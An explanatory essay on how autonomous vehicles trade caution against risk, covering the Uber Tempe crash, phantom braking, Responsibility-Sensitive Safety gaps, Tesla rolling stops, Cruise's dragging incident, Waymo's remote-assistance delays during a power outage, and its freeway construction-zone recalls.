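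Removing the one-second pause would have made little difference by itself, because under Uber's jerk limit the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum and the car had only 1.2. The jerk limit, which looks like a passenger-comfort setting, therefore accounts for about half of the difference between a 35 mph impact and a complete stop. After the pause, no setting could have helped much, because the car had used almost 19 of its 22 metres and full braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 36 mph.

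The results depend on the assumptions, especially in the last row. If the brakes took a tenth of a second to respond, the car would hit the woman at about 7 mph instead of stopping in time. But she was walking, so a slower car would have given her more time to get out of the way.

The car had a much better chance 2.6 seconds before impact, when the label changed to bicycle. It was about 48 metres from the woman and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either of Uber's limits. But a lower braking threshold would not have made it stop, because none of the software's predictions had her entering the car's lane. The formula's result depends on the probability that engineers put into it, and here that probability was close to zero until the last moment.

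### Was this a trade-off between speed and accuracy?

Cooper and Levy blame the crash partly on the trade-off between accuracy and speed. They write that different sensors gave conflicting information about whether a pedestrian was in front of the car, that the car failed to decide what to do for "over six seconds", and that it had hit her by the time the sensors agreed.

The NTSB's timeline supports only part of this account. The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so it cannot have hesitated for more than six seconds. The sensors also never agreed that she was a pedestrian. Radar and lidar first gave her different labels, but the NTSB attributes every later label to lidar. Most of the changes were therefore between successive lidar readings, although the software combined data from all the sensors and disagreement between them may have played some part.

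For most of this time, the car drove on at about 44 mph because its software repeatedly predicted that the object would stay out of its way, not because it was waiting for certainty. A fixed rule made it pause and check only in the final second. That delay was part of the problem, but the larger failure was in how the software predicted movement.

Cooper and Levy's remedy is more convincing than their diagnosis. They argue that the car needed a way to recognise its own uncertainty and slow down, and that slowing was probably safe because there was no other traffic. A label that keeps changing is good evidence of uncertainty. If the car had begun braking at a gentle 2 metres per second squared 3.9 seconds before the crash, when it was 74 metres away, it would have reached the point of impact a second later, at about 23 mph, and the woman would have had more time to walk clear.

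They also doubt that the operator could have prevented the crash, citing a federal study in which drivers needed 17 seconds on average to regain full control from an automated system. But the NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time. The two figures describe different situations, because Uber's operator was supposed to be watching the road throughout, with hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake.

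### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

The NTSB also blamed Uber for failing to assess risks, supervise operators or guard against people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, and traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber rarely reviewed the video from the cameras pointed at its operators. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no safety division. The NTSB listed the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing,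 as further factors.

These failings matter for the braking rule because Uber relied on the operator to make up for a car that was slow to brake. If engineers can count on an operator to catch 99 hazards in 100, a hazard that the software misses does only a hundredth as much harm on average. With the earlier ratio of 1,000, that raises the threshold from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the operator is looking away a third of the time, the threshold should be no higher than about 0.3 per cent. Uber's pause also relied on the operator, though it was not a probability threshold, and the company was not checking whether that reliance was justified. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has no such backup.

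Uber had also disabled a backup by switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the braking system's performance somewhat.

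The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber changed its software after the crash to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed, and to brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber also removed the one-second pause, raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber then ran data from the crash through the new software, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

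Uber reported no increase in false alarms from these changes. This suggests that the pause had been making up for poor perception, and that better software could reduce both kinds of error at once. But by then Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, where a car has more time to check, so the result may not hold on the 45 mph Tempe road.

### Phantom braking

When a car brakes for no visible reason, drivers call it phantom braking. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated this by inserting false obstacles into a car's sensor data. On highways, the false obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of runs. None of these runs ended in a collision, but in 38.7 per cent of the affected runs the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds.

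In almost three-quarters of the false stops, the supposed obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Making the car wait that long before braking would presumably have prevented most of them, but at 65 mph it would also have added nearly nine metres to the stopping distance for every real obstacle.

In the same simulations, when the car overestimated distances by 20 per cent, it braked half a second late on average on highways. When it underestimated them, emergency braking became 46 per cent more frequent and average speed in stop-and-go traffic fell by 8 per cent. The lower speed would delay passengers and other drivers, though the car kept larger gaps to obstacles.

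Engineers can fix some causes of phantom braking without making the car less sensitive to real hazards. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an entry in a simulated driving competition. An early version of its emergency brake triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions. It also triggered in 29 of 46 runs where nothing was wrong, mostly because of cars parked along the kerb. The software drew a rectangle around each car in the camera image, and when it viewed a car at an angle, the corners of the rectangle stuck out past the wheels into the road. A tighter outline would remove many of these false alarms without changing the threshold for braking.

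The competition's scoring also penalised needless braking lightly. An entrant lost nothing if another vehicle hit its car from behind, and earned full marks for progress after covering 80 per cent of the reference distance. The team points out that the scoring rewarded its cautious braking, and that causing rear-end crashes would be a severe hazard on a real road. The designers of such a test set a value for C_false through their scoring rules, perhaps without noticing.

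The largest real-world case is NHTSA's investigation of about 695,000 Teslas, which it opened in 2022 after owners complained of unexpected braking. Each car had a driver who could override the system, so these were not AVs. The agency closed the investigation on July 2, 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

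NHTSA ended its investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas after reports of the problem fell, according to Sina Finance's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2* (2026). Tesla issued a software update in early 2022. NHTSA had 300 reports when it opened the investigation, then received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency also found that the braking had not moved the cars sideways in their lanes or brought following vehicles close enough to cause a collision.

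The drop is large enough that the problem almost certainly became less common, though the 300 may be a running total and owners can tire of complaining. Tesla could have reduced complaints about needless braking by making its software better at recognising real obstacles, or by making it less likely to brake for anything. To tell which, a regulator would also need to know how often the cars failed to brake when they should have.

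## How cautiously should a car drive in traffic?

Emergency braking matters only in the rare moments when something has gone wrong. For the rest of a trip, a car's behaviour depends on settings that determine how closely it follows the car ahead, how small a gap it will move into, whether it keeps to the speed limit when other drivers don't, and whether it stops fully at an empty junction. These settings affect how often emergencies arise, how much road each car uses, and how other people drive around it.

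### A formula for following distance

Three researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and automated driving technology, published a formula for following distance in 2017. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care, built from five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. For following distance, they consider what happens if the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The minimum gap is:

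d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2bᵣ) − v_f²/(2b_f)

- vᵣρ is the distance the rear car covers at its current speed vᵣ during its response time ρ.
- ½aρ² is the extra distance it covers if it is speeding up during that time, at an acceleration of at most a.
- (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2bᵣ) is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, if it brakes at bᵣ or harder.
- v_f²/(2b_f) is the braking distance of the front car, which travels at v_f and brakes no harder than b_f. The formula subtracts this because the front car keeps moving forward while it stops.

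If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. When the real gap falls below the minimum, the rear car may take up to the response time to react, then must brake at bᵣ or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule will never hit the car ahead, as long as that car brakes no harder than b_f and does not roll backwards.

Suppose one car is following another, both at 25 metres per second (56 mph). The engineers assume that the follower could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until it responds and then brake at 4, while the leader brakes at 8. With a response time of 0.2 seconds, the follower travels 5.0 metres at its original speed, another 0.04 metres because of the acceleration, and 80.6 metres while braking. The leader travels 39.1 metres while braking, so the follower needs a gap of about 47 metres. With a response time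 of one second, it needs 78 metres.

The gap also determines how many cars a lane can carry. A five-metre car with a 47-metre gap takes up about 52 metres of road, so at 25 metres per second about 1,740 cars pass a given point each hour.

| Response time | Follower's assumed braking | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 4 m/s² | 47 m | 1,740 |
| 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 78 m | 1,080 |
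| 0.2 s | 6 m/s² | 20 m | 3,640 |
| 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | 48 m | 1,710 |

Raising the follower's assumed braking from 4 to 6 metres per second squared more than halves the quick car's gap and doubles the lane's capacity. It shortens the slow car's gap by almost exactly as much as cutting the response time from a second to a fifth of a second would. These changes come from engineers' greater confidence in the brakes, the tyres and the road, with no change to the car itself.

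If the assumption about braking is wrong, the gap is too short. Suppose the quick car follows at 20 metres, but the road is wet and it can brake at only 4 m/s². If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower hits it at a relative speed of about 28 mph. The people in the front car share that risk, although nobody consulted them about the assumption.

The safe gap also depends on how hard the car ahead is assumed to brake. If engineers assumed that it could stop dead, the 47-metre gap would grow to 86 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally. They want regulation to set these assumed values, because they define what every driver may expect of everyone else. They would allow different values for human drivers and for wet or icy roads. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, adds regional custom as another factor.

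A follow-up paper, *Vision Zero* (2019), argues that RSS could eliminate crashes caused by driving decisions without reducing the flow of traffic. The proof requires all drivers to comply, and the claim about flow depends heavily on the values used in the formula. A busy freeway lane of human drivers commonly carries around 2,000 cars an hour, but three of the four rows in the table allow fewer. People reach that flow by following more closely than the formula would permit with the values in those rows, and they sometimes crash as a result.

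### Gaps that other drivers take

Lane changes raise a similar problem. Suppose an AV with the quick response time moves into a lane at 25 metres per second, and the human driver behind it takes a second to respond. Under the cautious braking assumption, the AV needs 47 metres in front and 78 metres behind, or an opening of about 130 metres including its own length. In a lane carrying 2,000 cars an hour, the cars are on average only 45 metres apart, measured from front bumper to front bumper.

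Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a rule under which a car may change lanes only if no other driver has to adjust. They reject it because a car that obeyed it would block traffic. Engineers therefore have to decide how much the car may make other people slow down.

Human drivers move into the space a cautious car leaves. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 nine-second recordings made by Waymo cars on highways and main roads. They found that human drivers cut in front of the Waymo 706 times and in front of another human-driven car 3,172 times. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.6 metres in front of the human-driven cars. The difference remained when they compared only cut-ins at similar speeds.

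The drivers may have been taking advantage of a car they expected to give way, or may have learned that it brakes reliably. In 91 per cent of the Waymo cases the gap was not closing when the other car cut in, so the cut-ins were also less dangerous than they would seem from distance alone. Gaps under five metres were rarer in front of the Waymo than in front of other cars. The recordings may be a weak basis for such comparisons. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) checked them against separately collected data on robotaxis in Phoenix and found reason to doubt that they accurately show real driving behaviour.

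Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that AVs keep at least two metres of extra room on highways. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) suggests roughly the opposite, that AVs should sometimes close the gap to less than 12 metres to prevent other drivers from cutting in. At 25 metres per second, that is well below the shortest gap in the table. But a longer gap gives other drivers more room to cut in, which can partly offset the benefit of the extra caution.

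### What cautious cars do to traffic

Research suggests that AVs could either ease or worsen congestion. *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting* (2025) cites some studies in which AVs smooth out stop-and-go traffic and others in which they increase car travel, which is a separate problem from how they drive.

*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) fitted the same mathematical model of car-following to recordings of automated and human-driven cars, then simulated lanes with different shares of AVs. At 10 metres per second (22 mph), AVs kept longer time gaps than human drivers, so a lane of AVs carried fewer cars. At 20 and 30 metres per second, AVs followed more closely than human drivers and the lane carried more. AVs therefore reduced capacity in slow, congested traffic, where drivers need it most.

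They also found that when the first car in a line of 100 varied its speed slightly, the variation could grow along the line. At 10 metres per second, in unfavourable mixtures of cars, it was up to 3.5 times as large by the end. At 20 metres per second it was up to 1.4 times as large, and at 30 it hardly grew. The growth was generally strongest where many AVs drove one behind another. At the higher speeds, lanes with many AVs could carry more cars at their peak, but their flow dropped more sharply once they became too full.

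Longer gaps would not necessarily calm the traffic. Lyu and colleagues recommend improving how AVs respond to speed changes ahead, which could calm it without reducing capacity. Their simulations cover one lane with no lane changes. AVs may also seem to follow closely at high speed partly because the high-speed recordings come from highways.

Song models a cut-in as a game in which the human driver knows that an AV will always brake. The driver accepts a 12-metre gap in front of an AV but insists on 23 metres in front of another person. When AVs made up half of the traffic, the capacity of a stretch of road with frequent lane changes fell by about 7 per cent. Capacity was lowest at an AV share of around 45 per cent and exceeded that of all-human traffic only above 85 per cent.

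The estimated loss of 7 per cent is probably too high. Song assumed that each aggressive cut-in disturbs traffic for 20 seconds, and with five seconds the loss was only about 1 per cent. Drivers in the model also accept about half the usual gap in front of an AV, whereas in the Waymo recordings the median gap was only about a fifth shorter. The effect also depends on how often human drivers meet AVs, so at a 2 per cent AV share it would be less than a tenth of what it is at 50 per cent.

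Cars that exchange information by radio could do much better, because each would learn sooner that the one ahead was braking. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, describes research in which ordinary adaptive cruise control did not meaningfully change highway capacity. A lane in which every car cooperated by radio could carry about 4,000 vehicles an hour, but mixed traffic is far from that.

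### Tesla's rolling stops

Companies already choose how cautious their cars are. In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" feature to its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software, a driver-assistance system that a human driver has to supervise. Tesla described the feature in a filing with the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). If the owner had switched the feature on, a car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping when the software had a clear enough view and detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Every road at the junction also had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

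Tesla's "rolling stop" feature had been in use for about 15 months when the company met NHTSA twice in January 2022. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall all 53,822 affected cars and disable the feature with a software update. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla tells owners that it acted "proactively". Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been "no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022).

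Musk had a point that the risk is small, since a car braking hard from 5.6 mph needs only about half a metre to stop once the brakes are on. But the time saved by not stopping is also small, perhaps a second or two per junction. The main danger is that the software misses a pedestrian, in which case the condition that no pedestrians are present offers no protection. A full stop gives the software a little longer to detect people, and it shows pedestrians that the car is giving way.

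Rolling stops were unusually easy for NHTSA to address because traffic law requires a full stop and Tesla had written the exception down. Speed has been harder to settle. In 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars whose software did not always follow speed limits or stop completely (Fortune, 2023). In October 2025 it introduced a "Mad Max" profile with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than the existing "Hurry" setting, according to release notes quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Reports of speeding and rolling through stop signs soon followed, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. NHTSA asked Tesla for information and stressed that the human driver was fully responsible for obeying the law (Claims Journal, 2025).

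On October 9, 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists an estimated 1,000 vehicles, three videos as evidence and no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate further. People worry about speeding in these zones because of how much it lengthens braking distance. If two cars brake equally hard from the same point, one at 25 mph and the other at 35 mph, the faster car is still going about 24 mph where the slower one stops.

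### Waymo becomes more assertive

Waymo moved in the same direction without publishing any numbers. The journalist Katherine Bindley told the radio station WUKY (2025) that when an early Waymo car reached a four-way stop at the same time as another car, it always let the other go first. By mid-2025, SFist (2025) was reporting that Waymo cars had begun to roll forward before a pedestrian had quite cleared the crossing.

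Waymo confirmed to Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that its cars now drive more assertively. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said Waymo wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because it needed this to expand in busy San Francisco. He said cars that are too passive become disruptive. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking a street with a double yellow line, where it is illegal both to cross the line and to obstruct traffic. Waymo cars now go around the truck, as most people would.

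One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown, after one sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now thinks the cars handle the area at least as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass uncomfortably close to things. A pedestrian was unhappy that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after seeing it make an illegal U-turn, but California law did not yet let them cite a car without a driver.

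Waymo reported at the time that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. That figure covers all its driverless miles, including those from the years when the cars drove more cautiously, so it can't show whether the change made the cars more or less dangerous.

A car programmed to go around obstacles can also do so when it shouldn't. In November 2026, a Waymo trying to get around highway patrol cars edged towards an opening beside them until officers closed it, as Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Later that month, the company recalled its robotaxis over closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand, Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Nobody has shown that the more assertive programming caused the incident. But the software has to distinguish a stopped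 delivery truck, which a car can sensibly pass, from a police line, which it shouldn't.

### Who pays for caution

Cautious driving can also injure people. Other vehicles often ran into the back of Uber's test cars before the Tempe crash. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reported that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres had injured test drivers in Waymo and Zoox cars, some of whom needed months off work. Stopping altogether is the most extreme form of caution, and on a freeway it can be fatal. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, reported a fatal rear-end crash in Mesa, Arizona, involving a Tesla that had stopped with its driver assistance engaged. The Tesla was not an AV, and stopping because of confusion is a separate problem from excessive caution, but a driver coming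 up behind faces the same obstacle.

RSS mostly doesn't account for these harms. Its rules make the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance, so a car that often slows for no good reason can comply perfectly and still be hit repeatedly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn against overly defensive driving, but their reason is that it confuses people and blocks traffic. A company that designs its cars only to avoid blame has little reason to consider the rear-end crashes that their excessive caution helps cause.

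Timid driving also takes longer. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* argues that anyone who drives conservatively in heavy city traffic will be cut off repeatedly and get nowhere. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she would not want to be stuck behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street, but she did not entirely trust the cars to judge when rolling through a stop was safe.

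Engineers can set how assertively a car behaves towards other cars separately from how assertively it behaves towards people on foot. At a four-way stop, a car that takes its turn mostly affects people with seat belts and airbags, and it may make traffic at the junction easier for them to predict. A car that starts moving while someone is still in the crossing saves its passenger very little time, because a person walking at normal speed crosses another lane in about two and a half seconds.

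## What should a car do when it cannot tell what to do?

Sometimes an AV's software cannot tell what to do because a traffic light is dead, a fire hose lies across the street or a sensor has failed halfway through a trip. A human driver would slow down, watch what other people do and improvise, but an AV falls back on a response that engineers chose in advance.

SAE International, which wrote the scale of automation levels, calls the aim of this response the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches to make a crash less likely when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. The definition doesn't specify where the car stops, so a car parked on a side street meets it, and one stopped in the middle lane of a freeway can too.

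### Stop, pull over, carry on or ask

Engineers have four main options, and a car may combine them, for instance by creeping forward while it waits for an answer.

| Fallback | Collision risk | Blocked road | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Low for people ahead, high for people behind on a fast road | A whole lane until the car moves | Someone may have to fetch the car |
| Pull over | The car has to keep driving, perhaps across another lane | Little, unless it stops in a bus or cycle lane | Few |
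| Carry on slowly | Depends on whether the software has misread the hazard | Slower traffic | None |
| Ask remote assistance | Same as stopping in the lane, if the car stops to wait | A lane for as long as the answer takes | One person for each open request |

The danger of stopping in a lane depends mostly on speed. Suppose the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 25 mph that driver needs about 26 metres to stop, and at 65 mph about 104. On a city street most drivers will see a stopped car in time, so the usual result is a queue. On a freeway at night, low-beam headlights may not reach 104 metres, so the people in the stopped car depend on its hazard lights and on how closely other drivers are watching.

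Carrying on slowly keeps traffic moving, but a slow car can still drive into a hazard. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because on faster roads they might detect a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA noted that while engineers worked on a permanent fix, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps so the cars would encounter fewer floods.

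Engineers also decide when a stopped car may move again. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. Waymo added that it had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which suggests that an effort to keep the road clear contributed to the fault. Engineers have to weigh blocking the street for too long against the risk of driving on while a child is crossing in front of the bus.

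### The Cruise crash

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise explained the manoeuvre in a recall filing the following month. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to get the car out of traffic. Most drivers would do the same after a scrape with another car, but in this case the car should have stayed where it was.

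The threshold formula for emergency braking also applies to this choice. Suppose dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives. The car should then stay put unless the chance that someone is underneath is below about 0.1 per cent. After a car has hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, that chance is far higher. But the software had misjudged the collision, so it chose a fallback based on the same faulty assessment that made a fallback necessary. A safer rule would let a car move after an impact only when it has positive evidence that nobody is near the wheels.

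Such a rule would leave more cars standing in the road after harmless bumps. San Francisco's fire department had complained for much of that summer about robotaxis stopping in its way, so Cruise had some reason to want its cars to clear the lane. The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise estimated that without the new software, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A small test fleet would rarely have such a crash, but a company driving millions of miles a week could expect several a year at the higher rate.

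California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, which Cruise disputed at the time. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. A California Assembly paper lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver.

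### Remote assistance and the power failure

In remote assistance, the car sends a query to staff in an operations centre, who look at its camera images and confirm, say, that a lane is closed or that the car may go round an obstacle. The ADS still steers and brakes. In remote driving, a person controls the car from a distance. The California DMV's April 2026 rules set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

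Remote assistance makes it much less of a problem when a car cannot tell what to do, as long as few cars need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, adding to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service that evening.

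Waymo explained the cause a few days later. Its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and some cars waited a long time for answers. Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was younger, and would now adapt them to its larger scale.

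A queue example with invented numbers shows why the delays got so bad. Suppose a company has 600 cars on the road and each asks for help once every two hours on average. That makes five requests a minute. If each takes one minute to answer, five staff are busy on average. Since requests arrive unevenly, the company needs spare staff. With eight on duty, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about three seconds, and with six it rises to about 35 seconds.

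Then the lights go out across the city, and each car asks for help after every ten minutes of driving. If all 600 cars kept moving, they would send 60 requests a minute, but eight people can answer only eight. The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars send no further requests. Since each answer allows ten minutes of driving, eight answers a minute can keep only 80 cars moving. The other 520 are stopped, and each waits over an hour for its answer. More than half the fleet would be stopped within ten minutes of the lights failing.

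Hiring more people would help little. Sixteen people would keep 160 cars moving and leave 440 stopped. To serve the whole fleet promptly, the company would need more than 60 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests works much better. If the cars crossed nine in ten dead signals without asking, requests would fall to about six a minute, which eight people could handle. But nobody would check those crossings, so nobody would catch the software's mistakes before a car entered the junction.

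The ordinary workload can also be much heavier than in this example, where each car needs help less than 1 per cent of the time. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, wrote in November 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At that rate, 600 cars would keep 12 to 24 people busy, before any allowance for surges.

### When every car does the same thing

When one robotaxi stops at a junction because it cannot tell what to do, it is a nuisance, but other drivers go round it. During the power failure, many robotaxis stopped within a short time because they ran the same software and met the same problem. Human drivers also get confused at dead signals, but they usually work out what to do separately and in different ways.

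The harm grows faster than the number of stopped cars. Suppose a street has two lanes in one direction, and a stalled car blocks each lane 1 per cent of the time. If the stalls are independent, both lanes are blocked together 0.01 per cent of the time, or about nine seconds a day. If an outage raises the figure for each lane to 30 per cent, both are blocked 9 per cent of the time. A 30-fold increase in the time each lane is blocked therefore increases the time both are blocked 900-fold. The effect would be stronger if cars tended to stall at the same spot.

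Stopping to ask for confirmation may well be the safest thing for a single robotaxi to do at a dead traffic signal, and an evaluator could watch it do so a thousand times without finding a fault. But testing one car would not show whether there are enough people to answer if many cars send the same request within the same ten minutes.

Shared software also has an advantage, because a company can correct every car at once. In June 2026, Waymo gave its whole driverless fleet a software fix for a freeway fault within two weeks. Nobody can retrain four thousand human drivers that quickly. But an update with a new mistake spreads equally fast.

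### In the way of ambulances

A car that stops for safety can put someone else at risk if it stops in front of an ambulance. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless systems about what it called a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. The agency had recorded cars blocking the paths of ambulances and firefighters, driving into active emergency scenes, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

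Fixing one of these failures can make the other worse. If engineers make a car stop more readily near flashing lights, it is less likely to enter a fire scene but more likely to block the next fire engine. If they make it move out of the way more readily, it may pull into the space where crews are working. A general rule to stop or to move is not enough, because the car has to work out where the emergency vehicles are going.

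NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called the inability to detect and respond to such scenes a "functional insufficiency", according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The term comes from the ISO standard for systems that cause harm even though no part has failed, so Morrison was treating the behaviour as a design flaw. The agency planned to meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. It specified no penalties, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

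California's April 2026 rules are more concrete. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them a way to override a vehicle and move it by hand. Local officials can declare a zone off limits, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars out of it. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised, so the state can count stoppages that cause no crash.

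The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so cars may still be in the street after two minutes. Suppose hoses and parked fire engines confuse 30 cars inside the zone, and each car needs a minute of help. Eight staff with no other requests would take about four minutes to help them all, so the company would have met the deadline while some of its cars were still in the way.

### Waymo on the freeway

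Waymo's cars stopped too readily in the power failure, but on freeways they have mostly kept driving when they should have stopped. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a total of six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix on April 11 and 19, 2026. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off closed lanes. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026).

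Waymo gave two causes. In some cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone. In others it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so the car entered a closed lane to stay away from them. In a planner that adds up weighted penalties, the second cause means that the penalty for crossing a line of cones was too small relative to the others. No fallback was triggered because in every case the software had a plan that it rated as acceptable.

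Waymo stopped driving on freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority. It also slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one, a mild response to weak evidence. The company gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that freeway driving resumed on June 25 and that Waymo was about to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July.

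The fix did not stop the incidents. Waymo recorded eight more involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. That makes eleven, compared with thirteen in the spring. The fleet had grown in between, however, and it is impossible to tell whether the rate fell without the number of freeway miles driven in each period. After the first construction recall, Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes about AV safety, had already questioned how Waymo validates its quick fixes, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. The autumn incidents make his criticism look stronger.

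On November 6, the day after the three cars entered the closure on Route 101, another car tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan explains that this creates a gap so that crews can clear debris or a crash further on. The road beyond the officers may look open to a car's sensors, and the patrol cars are the only sign that it is closed.

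The DMV based its November 11 order as much on repetition as on any one event. Its spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into zones where workers and equipment were present, and said these came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported. The order covers Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and commercial service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

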